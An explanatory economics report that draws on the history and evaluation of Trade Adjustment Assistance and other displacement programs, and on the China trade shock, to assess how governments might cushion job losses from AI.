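# What trade shock adjustment programs predict about cushioning AI job displacement

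## What adjustment programs do and how their effects are measured

Adjustment programs are public programs that help workers hurt by an economic change that should benefit the country as a whole. The usual case is freer trade, which helps shoppers and exporters but eliminates jobs at particular plants. The best-known American example, Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), began in 1962 for workers displaced by trade and has taken no new workers since 2022. The economist Nicholas Kaldor set out the reasoning for such programs in 1939, arguing that a government could tax those who gain from lower tariffs, pay those who lose, and leave nobody worse off.

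*Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Equitable Growth, 2026) describes the losses that adjustment programs address as large, lasting and concentrated on people whom officials can identify. These features distinguish the programs from aid to the long-term poor and ordinary help in a recession. The paper reviews the history of trade adjustment because AI could displace office workers as well as factory workers. Nobody has yet run a large program for people who lose their jobs to AI, so the evidence on what such a program would do comes mostly from trade.

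### What a displaced worker loses

Take a claims processor at an insurance company who earns $50,000 a year and loses the job because the company no longer needs the work done. Economists call this job displacement: the loss of a steady job because the employer cuts or moves the work, and not through the worker's own conduct. Suppose she searches for six months and then accepts a job at $40,000. (The two salaries come from an illustration in Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*; the six months are invented.)

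The months without pay cost her $25,000. The lower wage then costs her $10,000 a year for as long as the gap lasts, so four years after losing her job she is $60,000 behind, before tax and before any help. She has also lost the use of skills specific to her old company, such as knowing its software, policies and awkward cases, for which a new employer will pay little. This loss isn't counted separately because it shows up as fewer and lower job offers.

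Her case is fairly ordinary. The standard estimate comes from *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993), which found that long-tenured workers displaced from distressed firms lost an average of 25 percent of their earnings a year. Estimates since then range from 15 to 25 percent, according to *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025). Losses are much larger when unemployment is high. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) followed American men for 20 years after mass layoffs and added up their losses, discounting later years at 5 percent. Men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old pay, compared with 2.8 years when unemployment was above 8 percent. For a man who had earned $50,000 a year, those losses are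 $70,000 and $140,000.

The source of displaced workers' earnings losses also changes over time. *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury 2017) uses unusually good data from Washington State, where employers report hours as well as earnings. Five years after losing their jobs in the Great Recession, displaced workers there earned 16 percent less than comparable workers. In the first year, almost all of the loss came from working fewer hours. After that, hours recovered much of the way, but hourly wages hardly recovered. The estimated split between hours and wages differs between drafts, and in a later version Lachowska and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to lower hourly wages.

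Why wages stay down is less settled. One reason is that some employers pay more than others for the same work, and a worker who leaves one of them loses the premium. This accounts for 17 percent of the loss in the later Washington paper. *The Firm's Role in Displaced Workers' Earnings Losses* (Moore and Scott-Clayton, 2025) attributes to it a quarter of a 22 percent long-run loss in Ohio, and half of the loss for people laid off from manufacturing. Even good retraining can't recover this share of the loss, because the premium came from the employer rather than the worker's skills.

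Average losses hide large differences among displaced workers. Hanushek and colleagues traced everyone displaced by firm closures in West Germany between 2000 and 2005 and found that the most common loss over five years was only about three months' pay. Roughly a quarter of the workers came out ahead, while a minority had catastrophic losses that raised the average. The underlying working paper, *Adjusters and Casualties* (2025), could barely predict who would be in that minority. Even colleagues from the same firm, of the same age, sex and education, fared very differently. Officials who wanted to reserve help for the worst cases would therefore struggle to identify them on the day of the layoff. The workers who lost least had changed occupation, industry or region quickly.

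The most recent American figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), which counted 3.3 million people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 66.1 percent were working again, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labor force. Among those who had lost one full-time job and found another, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. The survey has no comparison group, so these figures don't measure how much displacement lowered workers' employment or earnings.

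### Four instruments, and ordinary unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance is the baseline. It replaces part of a worker's pay whatever the cause of the layoff, for 26 weeks in most American states, and stops when the worker finds a job. At the average benefit of about $5,000 a quarter that Hyman and colleagues use, the claims processor would recover about $10,000 of the $25,000 she lost while searching. She would get nothing toward the $10,000 a year she loses afterwards. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping displacement from AI would call for other policies as well.

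Retraining aims to replace lost skills so that workers can earn a higher wage. The state pays for a course and often extends unemployment benefits so that the student can afford to finish it. Students usually don't work during the course, so training lengthens their time without a wage. Wage offers also tend to worsen the longer a person is out of work, a pattern economists call duration dependence. A course therefore has to raise later earnings by enough to cover these losses as well as the tuition.

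Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the gap when a displaced worker's new job pays less than the old one. Under the American version, which was open to TAA workers aged 50 and over, the claims processor could have drawn half of her $10,000 gap, or $5,000 a year, for up to two years. Because she gets the money only if she takes a job, the offer should also shorten her search, since a $40,000 job would bring in $45,000 while the payments last. The program provides no training, so any new skills would have to come from the job itself. Wage insurance also avoids the German problem of not knowing in advance who will suffer, since it pays most to those whose wages fall most, but it pays nothing to those who never find work.

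The other two instruments, short-time work and employer subsidies, operate through the employer. In short-time work, such as Germany's well-known Kurzarbeit scheme, a firm cuts hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. If the job survives, the worker avoids all three losses but takes home less pay for a while. A retention subsidy also aims to prevent displacement, by paying a firm to keep workers on the payroll. A hiring credit pays a firm to add workers, which should shorten the time without pay for people already out of a job. Both subsidies have a windfall effect, meaning that some of the money goes to jobs that would have survived, or hires that would have happened, without it. Paying firms to keep workers can also slow reallocation, the movement of workers from shrinking firms and occupations to growing ones.

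### Why a comparison with non-participants misleads

Comparing people who took a training program with people who did not can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect, as the economist Robert LaLonde showed in 1986. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews and reanalyzes the case. The National Supported Work program of the 1970s gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of supervised training. Its operator chose participants by lottery, so LaLonde had a roughly correct estimate of the program's effect. Men who won a place earned about $886 more in 1978 than men who lost the lottery.

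He then dropped the men who had lost the lottery and compared the trainees with men from national surveys, using the standard statistical adjustments of the time. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, which implied that the program had made its participants poorer. The problem was that the trainees had earned about $3,000 on average in 1975, while the men in the surveys had earned $14,000 or $19,000.

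Later economists did better by comparing the trainees only with survey men who resembled them. Imbens and Xu find that modern methods then give similar estimates. They also ran a placebo test, which estimates the program's effect on something it cannot have affected, in this case earnings in 1975, before the training. These placebo estimates should have been zero, but most were not. The two groups still differed in some way that the records did not capture, which could bias estimates of the program's effect even when the methods agreed.

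Jacobson and colleagues found that displaced workers' earnings start to fall before the layoff, a decline economists call the Ashenfelter dip. People often enter programs when their earnings are lowest. Some recovery would have happened anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the program's effect. The problem is worse for wage insurance because only people who have found a job receive it. Recipients would have a higher employment rate than other displaced workers even if the program did nothing. Much of the older evidence on TAA has similar weaknesses because evaluators compared its recipients with jobless workers who drew only unemployment insurance.

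### Three ways to find a fair comparison

In a randomized trial, a lottery decides who is offered the program. The two groups then differ only by chance, so any sizable gap in their later earnings is due to the program. A small trial cannot detect crowd-out, which happens when a trainee gets a job that another applicant would otherwise have taken. That job counts as a success in the trial, even though the country has gained nothing. The two designs below cannot detect crowd-out either.

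A cutoff comparison, or regression discontinuity, compares people just on either side of a rule's threshold. American wage insurance began at age 50, so Hyman and colleagues compared workers who lost their jobs just after turning 50 with workers who lost them just before. Job prospects change little overnight, so a jump in employment at exactly 50 points to the program. The researcher has to check that people could not choose their side of the cutoff and that nothing else changes there. Disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. To account for this, Hyman and colleagues measured the same jump among workers whom the Labor Department had turned down for TAA and subtracted it. The resulting estimate applies to people near the cutoff and gives little information about the effect on a 30-year-old.

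The comparison between strict and lenient officials relies on their disagreement over similar cases. Laid-off workers could get TAA only if a Labor Department investigator certified that trade had caused the layoff. Investigators had considerable discretion, and which one handled a petition was largely a matter of chance. Suppose a strict investigator and a lenient one each receive 100 similar cases, with one worker per case. The strict one approves 50 and the lenient one 70. Some years later, the lenient investigator's 100 workers, including the 30 who were refused, earn on average $1,000 a year more than the strict one's. The 20 extra approvals must account for the whole $100,000 annual difference, or $5,000 a year each.

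According to *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), this calculation requires that assignment to officials be as good as random and that the official affect the worker only through the decision. An investigator who also gave career advice would bias the comparison. With many officials, the researcher should measure each one's leniency without the worker's own case, so that the worker's outcome doesn't affect the measure. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes tests for the main conditions. Even when all the conditions hold, the estimate covers only layoffs on which investigators would disagree. It leaves out layoffs that every investigator would have approved, which may be the ones where trade did the most damage.

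With any study design, economists have to say whether they measure the effect of being eligible or the effect of taking part. If 100 workers are eligible, 25 enroll, and average earnings across all 100 rise by $1,000, then the gain per participant is $4,000, provided that the other 75 were unaffected. That is often a fair assumption for a training course, but it fails for wage insurance. An eligible worker may search harder because of the promised payment and find a job that pays more than her old one, so the program raises her earnings even though she never receives a payment. Hyman and colleagues therefore report only the effect of eligibility. Governments also need this estimate when they decide whom to cover, because they can offer a program but can seldom make people use it. The share of eligible people or firms that use a program is called take-up, and when it is low, the average effect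 of eligibility can be close to zero even if the program helps those who take part.

### What a dollar buys

Programs differ in cost as well as effect, and economists increasingly compare them by the marginal value of public funds (MVPF):

$$\text{MVPF} = \frac{\text{what beneficiaries would pay for the program}}{\text{program cost} - \text{savings to the government budget}}$$

Suppose the government gives a displaced worker $4,000, which she values at $4,000. The payment leads her to return to work sooner, so she pays $600 more in tax and draws $1,400 less in unemployment benefits, which reduces the net cost to $2,000. The marginal value of public funds (MVPF), the benefit to the recipient divided by the net cost to the government, is then 2. If the payment had instead kept her out of work longer and cost the government another $1,000, the MVPF would be 4,000 divided by 5,000, or 0.8. If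 the added taxes and saved benefits came to more than $4,000, the program would have paid for itself. Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020), in *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, call the MVPF infinite in that case.

The marginal value of public funds divides what beneficiaries would pay for a program by its net cost to the government. A cash transfer that changes nobody's behavior scores exactly 1. Across 133 American policies, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser found that most of those aimed at adults scored between 0.5 and 2, and Hyman and colleagues put past estimates for unemployment insurance between 0.4 and 1. Someone who cares more about displaced workers than about the taxpayers who fund them can reasonably favor a program that scores 0.8. The measure suits small policy changes best. A national response to AI would be a large one, and Finkelstein and Hendren (2020) warn in *Welfare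 Analysis Meets Causal Inference* that it is much harder to work out what beneficiaries would pay for large changes.

### When a result carries over

A good estimate from the trade era describes particular workers in a particular labor market, and it applies to people displaced by AI only if the mechanism behind it still operates. Retraining raises pay when employers want the new skill and continue to want it, which is less likely if AI is acquiring the same skill. Wage insurance speeds up the return to work when jobs are available, even if they pay less. Short-time work saves jobs when the lost hours eventually return, and hiring credits depend on firms that are already close to hiring.

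Hyman and colleagues built a model of job search that reproduces their results fairly well, then removed duration dependence, so that wage offers no longer fell with time out of work. Wage insurance still reduced time without a job, but the reduction was about 40 percent smaller. If AI lowers the pay offered to all claims processors, however long they have been out of work, returning to work quickly will protect them less than it protected factory workers in 2010.

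## How AI displacement differs from the China trade shock

Economists call the surge of Chinese manufactured goods into other countries' markets the China shock. China's economic reforms set it off, and its busiest phase began when China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of American spending on manufactures that went to Chinese goods rose from 0.7 percent in 1991 to 2.0 percent in 2000 and 7.9 percent in 2007, then levelled off. The usual estimate is that these imports eliminated about 2 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011.

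Few economists expected the damage. Trade models of the time predicted that workers would move to other industries and regions, spreading the losses thinly across the country. An earlier review by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, *The China shock*, weighed the benefits to consumers against large adjustment costs, which were most visible in the local labor markets where the exposed industries had clustered.

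### Places recovered and workers did not

To measure how hard the shock hit each part of the country, Autor and colleagues used commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where most people both live and work. A zone's exposure is

$$\Delta IP_i = \sum_j s_{ij} \, \Delta IP_j$$

where $s_{ij}$ is industry $j$'s share of the jobs in zone $i$ in 2000, and $\Delta IP_j$ is the growth in Chinese imports in that industry from 2000 to 2007, divided by the size of the American market for its goods in 1991. Take an invented town with 10 percent of its jobs in furniture and none in any other industry that competes with China. If Chinese furniture imports grew by 30 percent of the market, the town's exposure is 3 percentage points.

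American demand can also increase imports, so the researchers isolated the part of import growth that came from changes in China. They then followed individual workers in 43 states from 2000 to 2019. The method compares more exposed zones with less exposed ones, so it can estimate only relative effects, not a national total.

Areas exposed to Chinese import competition lost factory jobs and did not get them back. After 2010, other industries added more jobs than the factories had lost, mostly in hotels, restaurants, shops, schools and local medical services. These industries tend to pay the same worker less than other industries would.

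Autor and colleagues trace the job recovery almost entirely to young adults and to immigrants taking their first American jobs. Very few former factory workers took the new jobs. People who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to end up without a job or in lower-paid work outside manufacturing, and less likely to take a job in another zone. *Places versus People* reports that migration into and out of the exposed zones stayed low through 2019. A town could therefore gain jobs while more of its original workers went without one, and an official who watched only the local job count would have thought the problem was over.

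The workers who fared worst had no college degree, low initial earnings and jobs in the lower-paying factory industries. Many other manufacturing workers also had well-paid jobs to lose. In 2000, 84 percent of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid an above-average premium, compared with 39 percent of workers elsewhere. Among workers without a degree, 40 percent of those in manufacturing were in the top third of American earners, compared with 23 percent of those in other sectors. These figures show the employer premium from the previous section on a national scale.

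Chinese imports did much less harm in some other countries than in the United States. Germany and Switzerland lost fewer jobs because their exports to China grew strongly, while US exports did not grow comparably. Japanese areas that specialized in industries with large import growth gained jobs, partly because firms there bought Chinese components. TAA was open to new workers throughout these years, but according to Equitable Growth, it failed to reach many of the workers Congress designed it for.

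### Why technology makes a new job harder to find at the old wage

A factory closure leaves a worker's skills intact, even if fewer employers want them. New technology can also change what an occupation requires, so that the worker no longer qualifies for its remaining jobs.

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, measured how much technological change contributes to the earnings workers lose after displacement. They used nearly all online job advertisements in the United States to track how quickly each occupation's demand for computer and software skills grew between 2007 and 2017, then compared that growth with the change in earnings of workers displaced from that occupation. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most. Technological change accounted for 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss, though this share may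 overlap with the loss from leaving a high-paying employer.

Braxton and Taska attribute the losses to workers who had to switch out of the occupations that technology had changed most. For example, if insurers now expect claims processors to supervise an automated system, a processor who has never used one might become a receptionist. Her experience with customers and records would still count, but the pay would be lower.

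German evidence supports this. According to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, Nedelkoska and colleagues found that displaced workers changed occupation 11 to 12 times as often as otherwise identical workers who kept their jobs. Fifteen years later, those who had switched still earned 16.5 percent less than they would have in their old occupation. Workers who found a new job in the same occupation lost significantly less.

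This seems to conflict with a finding by Hanushek and colleagues, also from Germany, that the workers who lost least had changed occupation, industry or region quickly. The conflict may be because the averages combine people who leave for a better offer with people who leave because nobody in their field will hire them. If so, how much workers lose by switching depends heavily on how many decent jobs are open in neighboring occupations.

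Technology can hurt workers even in occupations that it helps to grow. In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues compared the text of patents with descriptions of job tasks to separate inventions that replace workers' labor from those that make it more productive. Labor-saving inventions predicted lower earnings and more job loss for all kinds of workers. Inventions that made labor more productive raised total employment and pay in the occupations they affected, but predicted losses for older and highly paid workers already in those occupations. Similarly, total employment recovered in towns exposed to Chinese imports, but the workers who were there before the shock did not share in the recovery.

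All of this evidence concerns earlier technology. Braxton and Taska's figure describes occupations that continued to exist but required more software skills. If AI instead does most of an occupation's work, even a worker with up-to-date skills might have no job there to return to.

### AI and employment in late 2026

The most discussed estimate of AI's effect on jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group (summarized in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

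They also warn that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates are higher than before the pandemic, and many firms that hired heavily during it have since cut back. The estimate also depends on the trend line. The gap is about 4.5 percent of the projected total, so growth two-thirds of a percentage point below the old trend for seven years would produce all of it. An aging workforce or lower immigration might account for some of that slowdown.

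RAISE US has ties to companies that sell AI. Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded it to help workers adapt, and its main partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly moved. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, compared college majors by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or assist. A high score does not by itself predict job loss, but new graduates from the most exposed majors started out with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying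 sectors. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) likens the job market for computer science majors to that of a major recession.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used data from ADP, a large American payroll company, and found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

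By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard 2025) linked surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and found that AI chatbots had no measurable effect on either. The estimates ruled out average changes larger than 1 percent. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work unsupervised. The results may also be compatible with the American ones, because a firm can hire fewer juniors without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff.

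The latest monthly figures are better for office workers than the long-run gap suggests. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, about 70,000 of them in professional and business services, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that openings also rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. One month of data doesn't settle much, though. At 70,000 jobs a month, closing a gap of 1.5 million would take about 21 months even if the trend line did not rise, and many jobs in professional and business services are not office jobs.

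The data show a weak job market for young people in fields exposed to AI and a long shortfall in white-collar hiring, but not mass displacement of established office workers. AI is a plausible cause of the weak market for young people, since the weakness appears where exposure is highest. There is much less evidence that AI caused the national hiring shortfall.

### Six differences that bear on adjustment programs

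The table compares AI displacement with the trade shock that earlier adjustment programs addressed. It covers six features that could change whether a program works, and shows how much economists have measured for AI.

| Feature | China shock | AI in late 2026 | Basis for the AI column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 2 million jobs in 12 years | 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than trend | Gap measured; AI's share of it and future speed are conjecture |
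| Pay and education | Mostly workers without degrees, many in well-paid industries | New graduates so far; perhaps clerical workers next | Graduates measured; others projected |
| Geography | Clusters of factory towns | Probably more dispersed | Conjecture |
| Layoffs or jobs never offered | Layoffs and plant closures | Few layoffs, slow hiring | Measured; AI's role uncertain |
| Jobs to move to | Growing, often at lower pay | Growing outside offices; nearby office jobs also exposed | Current growth measured; later growth projected |
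| Permanence | Factory jobs did not return | Unknown | Conjecture |

AI could displace workers much faster than the China shock did, which matters a great deal for a program that needs months to approve each group of workers. The China shock eliminated roughly 170,000 jobs a year. If the whole white-collar gap opened after April 2023, it grew by about 430,000 jobs a year, and AI would have to account for well over a third of that to match the pace of the China shock. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published scenarios for three levels of disruption, and *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reports that a loss of that size is possible within four years. Applied to 31.9 million jobs, this would be about 1.6 million a year, nearly ten times the pace of the China shock. However, the scenario comes from a company that sells the technology, and current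 layoff figures look nothing like it.

**Pay and education.** AI may displace many workers with low pay or no four-year degree, although people often expect it to affect well-paid professionals and the graduate data give that some support. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026), in *Workforce in motion*, a study by the consultancy McKinsey, estimate that more than 70 percent of the employment in declining occupations could be in the bottom two-fifths of the wage distribution, mainly in office support, retail and transport. Heck, Muro and colleagues (2026), in *How AI may reshape career pathways to better jobs*, count more than 15 million workers without four-year degrees in highly exposed jobs. A program for displaced "white-collar workers" might therefore serve many more claims processors than lawyers. Professionals could more easily live on savings while they searched for work, but a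 fixed cap on benefits would replace a smaller share of their higher wages.

**Geography.** Chinese imports harmed whole towns as well as the workers who lost pay. Studies of the years up to 2007 found that imports cut local tax revenue and public services and raised the share of children living in poverty. Equitable Growth suggests that AI job losses could be less concentrated, since insurers, banks and law firms have offices almost everywhere. Dispersed losses would do less harm to individual towns, and more displaced workers could find jobs without moving, a step few factory workers took. But the losses would also be harder to measure. Autor and colleagues could estimate the effect of imports because some places were far more exposed than others. If AI reaches every city at about the same time, economists will lose much of that comparison, and governments may have to act on worse evidence.

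American adjustment programs start with a layoff, but the evidence on AI so far shows experienced workers mostly keeping their jobs and young people struggling to find a first one. After the China shock, young people took the new jobs and older workers bore the losses. In October 2026, employers laid off or discharged 1 percent of workers, close to the lowest rate on record, and hired 3.4 percent. A graduate who never gets a first job in accounting has not been displaced from a job, and no investigator can certify why an employer never made an offer. Slow hiring would hurt older workers too if layoffs rose, because fewer employers would be hiring.

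A factory worker in 2005 could find work in the growing service sector, though at lower pay. An office worker in 2026 also has growing sectors to look at, since employment outside white-collar work has risen by millions, but getting into them is difficult. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million Americans in declining occupations may need new kinds of work, or 6 to 16 million depending on how fast firms automate. Only one in seven could move to a growing job with little or no retraining, and about 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential or certificate. Much of the growth would be in health care, construction and management.

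These are a consultancy's projections, and they cover all automation as well as other trends. They fit what has happened to workers who already had health care experience. About three-quarters of those displaced from the sector were working again by January 2026, compared with two-thirds of displaced workers generally, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Three-fourths of long-tenured workers displaced from jobs in health care*. A former claims processor lacks that experience, and her easiest moves are to other office jobs, which AI may also be shrinking. Heck and colleagues find nearly 11 million workers without degrees in exposed "gateway" occupations, which have traditionally led to better-paid work, and expect AI to erode those routes. The Burning Glass report gives a somewhat more positive picture, since it also describes AI as opening new routes between jobs for people able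 to reach them. Evidence on whether training helps exposed workers reach those routes is still limited.

After China's share of the American market levelled off in 2007, the pressure on the remaining factories stopped growing as fast. The lost jobs did not return, however, and manufacturing fell from 14.2 percent of private employment in 2000 to 9.2 percent in 2019. AI, by contrast, is still improving quickly, so an occupation that looks safe now may be exposed in a few years. That would weaken programs whose benefits take a decade to repay their cost.

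Part of the current weakness in the job market could be temporary. Lower interest rates would revive some hiring, and the recruiter Bill Driscoll told Marketplace that companies that had hoped to replace staff with AI increasingly want people who can work alongside it. Governments would have to choose between keeping workers attached to their employers, which suits a temporary fall in demand, and helping them leave, which suits a permanent one. They would have to decide before they could tell from the data which kind of fall they faced.

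## Who Trade Adjustment Assistance reached

Displaced workers needed two approvals to get TAA, according to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Background Material and Data on Programs*. The Labor Department first decided whether a group of workers from one firm qualified, and a state agency then decided whether each member of the group did.

The group step began with a petition, filed by three workers together or on their behalf by their union, their employer or a local job center. A Labor Department investigator then checked three conditions, described in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (1987), a study for Congress. A significant number of workers had to have lost their jobs or be close to losing them, and the firm's sales or production had to have fallen. Imports of similar goods also had to have "contributed importantly" to the fall, meaning that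 they mattered as much as any other cause. For this last condition, the investigator needed proof that the firm's customers had switched to foreign suppliers, and looked back only two years.

Certified workers had a fairly generous choice of benefits besides wage insurance, which was for those aged 50 and over. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) explains that, under the rules Congress passed in 2015, TAA paid for retraining, and people in training could draw weekly income support for up to 130 weeks, including their time on unemployment insurance. In fiscal 2021, 51 percent of participants received training, 11 percent received wage insurance, and fewer than 1 percent received money to look for work in another area or to move there.

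### Approval rates moved more than the law did

President Kennedy proposed TAA as part of a bargain in which unions accepted lower tariffs and the government helped the workers hurt by them. George Meany, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called it indispensable to labor's support. But officials approved no petitions until November 1969, and by 1973 Meany was calling the program "burial insurance." Equitable Growth counts 26 petitions filed in the first six years or so. The 1962 law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss, and the Tariff Commission, which then ran the process, interpreted that requirement strictly.

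In 1974, Congress loosened the eligibility test by adopting the "contributed importantly" standard, and it had the Labor Department decide cases. The Office of Technology Assessment later tabulated the results.

| Fiscal year | Share certified | Workers certified (thousands) | Workers applying (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 65% | 140 | 215 |
| 1980 | 81% | 685 | 841 |
| 1981 | 14% | 51 | 355 |
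| 1982 | 12% | 19 | 158 |
| 1986 | 55% | 93 | 168 |

About 592,000 of the workers certified in 1980 were auto workers, whom the Carter administration had decided to treat generously. Spending reached $1.6 billion that year. In 1981 the Reagan administration proposed cuts, and Congress lowered the weekly payment to the level of unemployment insurance and delayed it until that insurance ran out.

The approval rate fell from 81 to 12 percent in two years because officials began rejecting borderline petitions that they would earlier have approved under the same eligibility test. Congress had not put a stricter test into effect. Only about 700 of the auto workers who petitioned in 1981 worked for dealerships, and the Labor Department turned down workers at final assembly plants as often as workers at parts plants, 78 percent of the time in both cases. These figures don't support the department's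 explanation that many of that year's auto petitions came from dealerships and parts makers, which did not qualify.

Later Congresses widened the program, usually to win votes for a trade bill. In 1993 they added workers whose plants had moved to Mexico or Canada, in 2002 makers of components, and in 2009 service workers. The 2009 expansion and the Great Recession raised the number of certified workers to about 280,000 in fiscal 2010, the most since 1980. Because the 2015 law had an expiry date, new groups of service workers lost eligibility again in July 2021, and a year later the Labor Department had to stop investigating petitions altogether. The House passed two bills that would have extended TAA, but no extension became law.

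### How many displaced workers it covered

Between 2004 and 2006, when Chinese imports were growing fastest, TAA covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. In his Equitable Growth paper, Jacob Leibenluft compares these figures with the 2 million jobs that the China shock eliminated and concludes that the program failed to reach millions of the people it was meant to help.

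Comparing TAA's count of 130,000 workers with the roughly 170,000 jobs a year that the China shock eliminated overstates how much of that shock the program covered. The count also included workers hurt by imports from other countries and by plants moving abroad, so TAA must have reached a smaller share of the workers hurt by the China shock, though these totals don't show how much smaller. The training figure is more informative, because it shows that most certified workers never entered a course. The better recent studies find gains for those who did.

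From 2015 to 2017, about 3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for more than three years, according to the Century Foundation, a think tank that proposed an overhaul of TAA in 2019. The Labor Department certified 439,000 workers for TAA in that period, about 15 percent as many. Most of the 3 million had not lost their jobs to trade, so TAA was never meant for them. The comparison still suggests that a program restricted to one cause of job loss can reach only a small share of displaced workers.

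When TAA was at its largest, in the late 1970s and 1980, it mostly gave extra income to workers on long layoffs, not to workers who had permanently lost their jobs. Surveys from those years found that two-thirds of recipients eventually returned to their old jobs. Of the 1.3 million workers certified from 1975 to 1981, about 48,000 entered training.

### Slow payments and workers who never heard of the program

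In the same period, the average worker received a first payment 14 to 16 months after the layoff. By then, half or more were already back at work. Workers and unions typically took seven months to file a petition, often because they had not heard of TAA. The Labor Department was supposed to decide within 60 days but commonly took five or six months. State agencies then took another two or three months, sometimes because they had not told workers that they had been certified.

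Unions strongly influenced who applied. *Certifying Workers for Adjustment Assistance* (1977), by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that most nonunion workers did not know the program existed. Unions represented only 35 percent of manufacturing workers at the time but filed 80 percent of the petitions. Even among people who received payments, only one-third knew they could get training, and only one-eighth knew about the allowance for job hunting in another area. Some officials were also poorly informed. In 1983, the local office told certified steelworkers in western Pennsylvania that they could apply for income support but that there was no money for it, although they were legally entitled to it.

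Quick decisions also led to mistakes. GAO's *Dislocated Workers* (1992) found flaws in the investigation of 63 percent of the petitions it examined from 1990 and 1991, such as missing customer surveys and unchecked data. GAO blamed the time limits, which had pushed investigators into shortcuts. Some workers were wrongly refused and others wrongly approved. Congress nevertheless cut the deadline from 60 days to 40 in 2002, according to GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*. By 2019 the average petition took 100 days, the Century Foundation reported.

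Office workers displaced quickly by AI would put far more strain on such a system. GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2007) reported that the Labor Department certified about 1,700 petitions in fiscal 2004 and 1,400 in fiscal 2006. Petitions certified over the three years covered an estimated 400,000 workers, or about 85 per petition. If AI eliminated 1.6 million office jobs a year, as one Anthropic scenario implies, officials would have to approve nearly 19,000 petitions of that size a year, about 12 times as many. The number would probably be much higher, because a company cutting office staff may lay off five people in one place and two in another.

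### Proving that trade, or AI, took the job

Even a careful investigator with plenty of time would have struggled with some cases, because layoffs seldom have one cause. A firm facing foreign competition may also have old machinery, poor managers and customers whose tastes have changed. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that certification was good at excluding workers whom trade had not affected but much worse at including all those it had. The Labor Department certified shoemakers but not the workers who made rubber heels for the same shoes, because nobody was importing heels. A Pennsylvania steel company won certification one year and lost it the next, just before it closed, because there was no evidence that imports had risen in its final year.

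Automation made the problem worse. Suppose a toolmaker facing cheap imports replaces a third of its staff with machines, and its sales hold steady as a result. Imports led to those layoffs, but the workers don't qualify because the firm doesn't meet the second condition, that sales or production fell. The workers could have qualified if the firm had bought no machines and slowly lost its customers.

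Like the firm that bought the machines, an insurer that replaces claims processors with AI would probably handle as many claims as before, so its workers would fail TAA's condition on sales. A new test could drop that condition, and the TAA for Automation Act, a 2018 Senate bill, would have certified groups of workers whose employer had replaced human work with technology. But investigators would still need evidence of cause. In trade cases they can use customs records of imports and ask customers who supplies them now, whereas most of the evidence about AI is inside the company, where a single layoff may follow a software purchase, the loss of a big client and overhiring in 2021.

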